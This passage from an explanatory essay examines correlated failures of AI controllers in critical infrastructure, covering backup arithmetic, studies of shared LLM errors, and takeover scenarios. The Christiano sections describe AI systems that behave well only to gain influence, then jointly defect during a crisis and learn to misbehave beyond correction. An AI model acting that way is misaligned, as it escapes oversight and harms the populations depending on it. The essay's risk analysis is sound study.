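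A catastrophe by this route requires all four steps. If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 6% chance. Lowering one step to 5% would bring the total below 1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a critic needs a good argument against only one step.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. Suppose a town has three backups that each fail 1% of the times they are needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01³, or one in a million.

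Now suppose a tenth of each backup's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a fault in shared software. The probability of that cause is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. Separate failures that happen to coincide add less than one in a million. All three backups are therefore about a thousand times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent.

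| Number of backups | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

When backups can fail from the same cause, a third or fourth adds almost no protection. The town would gain much more from backups that differ from one another. Cutting the share of failures that have a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth would make a joint failure about ten times rarer.

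Operators would struggle to learn from experience how often their backups fail together. If a town's backups all failed together in an average of one test per thousand, the town would have about a 90% chance of never seeing this happen in 100 tests.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Measurements on language models suggest that buying controllers from different companies helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set, against 13% for random guessing, and 60% of the time in the second, against 33%. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, to people as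 well as models.

Models from the same company more often made the same errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. The best controllers may therefore be the most likely to fail in the same way, even when different companies sell them.

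A group of models can outvote one model's mistake only if the others get the question right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. The vote did worse because the models that were wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested an old safety engineering technique: running several versions of a program and using the majority's output. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Combining five versions raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When a single model wrote all the versions,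 the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have allowed. In the 1980s, an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs by different human programmers also tended to fail on the same inputs.

Comparing models two at a time can understate the danger of all of them failing at once. Suppose controllers A, B and C face four equally likely situations:

| Situation | First set of controllers: which fail | Second set of controllers: which fail |
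|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both sets, each controller fails in half of the situations, and each pair fails together in a quarter of them, so someone who checked only pairs would see no difference. But the controllers in the first set never all fail at once, while those in the second do so in a quarter of the situations.

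Real models lean towards failing together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while the agreement between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

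These studies used test questions and did not measure how often controllers of physical equipment fail together. Their evidence applies most directly to agents built on the large commercial language models. A water controller might instead be a small neural network that a local firm trained on one town's pipes, and its errors could have little in common with those of another town's controller.

Methods for making AI systems safe may share weaknesses as well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. They checked seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them. Learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and having a weaker model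 supervise a stronger one all fit easily into how companies train models today, and these three share almost all of their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if judging an answer turned out to be nearly as hard as producing it.

Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning, not by experiment, and call them exploratory. They also found that having two AIs debate before a human judge and adjusting a model's internal representations have mostly different weaknesses, so combining them might protect against more than either does alone.

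### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Christiano described a version of the four steps in 2019 and called it "correlated automation failure". In his account, AI systems run much of the economy, law enforcement and the armed forces before anything goes badly wrong. Some of them behave well in training only because good behaviour brings them influence. People notice and deal with individual failures, such as an automated company that runs off with its customers' money. But society grows more dependent on the systems until it could no longer recover from many failures at once.

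Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack pushes a few systems into unfamiliar conditions. Their failures make conditions stranger for other systems, which fail too, and frightened people make mistakes as well. The influence-seeking systems then stop behaving well, because they have more to gain from the aftermath than from the old order. The 300 towns could eventually rebuild, but Christiano expects the remaining AI systems in his scenario to be too sophisticated to get rid of.

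Critics in the discussion that followed found the account too vague about what would make the failure permanent. It was unclear whether AI would need to control armies or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough. They also argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would police one another. The critics added that the world's leaders could already do terrible damage by all staging coups on the same day, but that this possibility doesn't make such coups likely. One respondent cited China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without much coordination.

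Christiano argued in 2023 that AI systems would each have reason to behave as long as they could not overpower people, because people or other AI systems would stop any that misbehaved. Once they could overpower people by acting together, each would have reason to join in if it expected the others to. He compared this to a revolt or a coup, which can stay unthinkable for years and then happen quickly. A war could trigger it by making it harder for people to notice and respond to strange behaviour. He called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put the likelihood of such outcomes in the tens of percent.

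### Gradual disempowerment

A society could also lose control without any shock. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces human labour and judgement, that need weakens, and so does people's influence. Each system can then make the others worse. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby against laws that protect human jobs.

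What Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment could reduce people's ability to run systems by hand. If people expect AI to take over a job, fewer train for it and fewer employers pay for training, so the skill can start to disappear before the AI is good enough to do the job. A town that delayed buying an AI controller for its water system might still find that nobody had applied to join the crew.

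In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better. He thinks people would notice and organise, and that the resulting conflict could slow the process, reverse it or change its direction unexpectedly. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect those who resist to lose out to competitors who don't, and powerful AI to make it harder for people to coordinate. History supports Jedlička's claim that people resist unwelcome technologies, but it can't show whether they would succeed against one that had made their labour unnecessary.

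*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which less severe disruptions accumulate and wear down a society's resilience until one critical event triggers a catastrophe.

### Apollo Research's state of vulnerability

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separates the conditions for a disaster from the event that triggers it. It calls the conditions a "state of vulnerability", which a society reaches when an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough capability, access and permission to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. The trigger can be misalignment or a plain malfunction. In one such malfunction, older language models gave bizarre answers to a particular string of text because it had hardly ever appeared in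 their training data.

They expect economic and strategic pressure to push societies into this state, and argue that most paths from there end in loss of control because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. Even a small annual risk adds up. If a serious malfunction has a 2% chance each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 64%.

The step from a malfunction to a catastrophe is the weak point in the argument. Stix and colleagues define the vulnerable state as one where a trigger is enough to cause loss of control, so their conclusion follows largely from the definition. The main dispute is whether societies will enter such a state, and the paper gives no probability for that. It also separates disasters that people could contain at great cost from permanent ones, such as human extinction. Most of the concrete scenarios it found in the literature were containable.

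They advise deciding which uses of AI are too dangerous to allow, giving each system only the access and permissions its task requires, and preparing emergency plans. They would rule out giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

### Reasons to expect smaller failures

Small failures usually come first, and people learn from them. After the incidents described earlier, Railway, Replit and AWS all changed their systems to prevent a repeat. Shared controllers may even help, because if one town discovers a weakness, the supplier can correct it in all 300 by the next day.

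But companies don't always learn from each other's mistakes. CrowdStrike released its faulty update 17 years after Symantec made a similar mistake. An overnight update meant to correct systems in 300 towns could instead break them all. Christiano warned in 2019 that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into doing more. He added in 2023 that punishing a misaligned system for small misbehaviour could teach it to misbehave only when it can do so on a scale that nobody can correct.

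Another reason for optimism is that large outages have so far ended within hours or days. Even the Iberian blackout, the AWS outage and the CrowdStrike crash fell far short of catastrophe.

All of these recoveries relied on people who could still do the work and on surrounding systems that still worked. Spain restarted its grid partly with power from France and Morocco. If both neighbours had also lost power, Spain would have had to rely on its own power stations that can start without outside electricity. The record is also too short to rule out rare catastrophes. The outages are good evidence about systems that people can still run by hand, but much weaker evidence about systems that nobody can.

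Some organisations run dangerous systems for decades with few serious accidents, which counts against Perrow's pessimism. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley studied air traffic control, flight operations on aircraft carriers and a company that ran a nuclear plant. These high-reliability organisations, as the researchers called them, train constantly, keep spare people as well as equipment, and treat small errors as warnings. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank. This is an answer to Perrow's dilemma, because an organisation can be centralised on ordinary days and decentralise in a crisis.

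The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls that organisations were slow to admit, and took this as support for Perrow. Dulac and colleagues argue that some of the Berkeley examples were safe partly because their designers had loosened the coupling, as when air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart. Neither criticism shows that good organisation is useless. The main difficulty for AI control is that these organisations owe their safety records to skilled people who practise every day, and a town with an AI controller would be tempted to do without such people.

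AI may also make failures rarer. A good controller could forecast a cold spell better than a human crew and keep more water in the tanks beforehand, and current models already find the cause of many software failures. Suppose AI cuts the failure rate of each of the town's three backups tenfold, to 0.1%. If a tenth of the failures are still shared, the chance of losing all three falls from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand.

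But if the same AI model runs all three backups, any failure might affect all three. The chance of losing them all would then be 0.1%, the same as before, even though each backup would fail a tenth as often. Seeing fewer failures, the town's operators would reasonably feel much safer and might give up their manual controls.

Perhaps the best objection is that operators can refuse to give up those controls. Keeping the ability to run a system by hand needs no scientific breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues reply that firms with strict human oversight will lose to firms without it. That is plausible for trading companies and software firms, but much less convincing for a town's waterworks, which usually has no competitor and answers to a regulator that can require a crew practised in manual operation. Pressure to cut the budget is probably the greater danger there.

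### How much authority AI controllers have in 2026

AI agents such as Amazon's Kiro already change live cloud systems. One of the clearest cases of AI control over physical equipment dates from 2018, when Google let a system based on neural networks directly adjust the cooling in several of its data centres. The AI chose new settings every five minutes, a conventional control system checked them against safety limits, and operators could take over at any time.

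Finance has used automatic trading for decades, but much of it follows rules that people wrote, as it did at Knight Capital. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey predates the spread of capable AI agents, so the figure may be higher now.

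Power grids and waterworks seem to be further behind in giving AI control. Grid operators use machine learning mostly to forecast electricity demand and wind and solar output, while people and conventional automation do the switching. In water treatment, Monsia and colleagues ran their neural networks only in simulation. The security agencies that reported growing use of AI agents in critical infrastructure gave no count. Companies rarely publish how much authority their controllers have, so some may have given AI more control than outsiders know.

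The evidence is much stronger for some of the four steps than for others. Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, but nobody has shown this for the controllers of vital systems. Small studies of doctors and programmers give some evidence that people lose skills when AI does the work. Shocks that hit many systems at once, such as CrowdStrike's update, are common.

There is no direct evidence for the final step, because there is no known case of AI controllers in several vital systems failing together, let alone for longer than people could cope. Stix and colleagues noted in 2025 that experts generally considered AI too limited to cause a loss of control, and Christiano thought in 2023 that "we'd probably be OK" if every system trained with deep learning turned against people at once. Both judgements depend on how capable the systems are and how much people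 rely on them, so they will need revising as either grows. A region could test how well it would cope by switching several services to manual operation on the same day and measuring how long the crews could keep them running.
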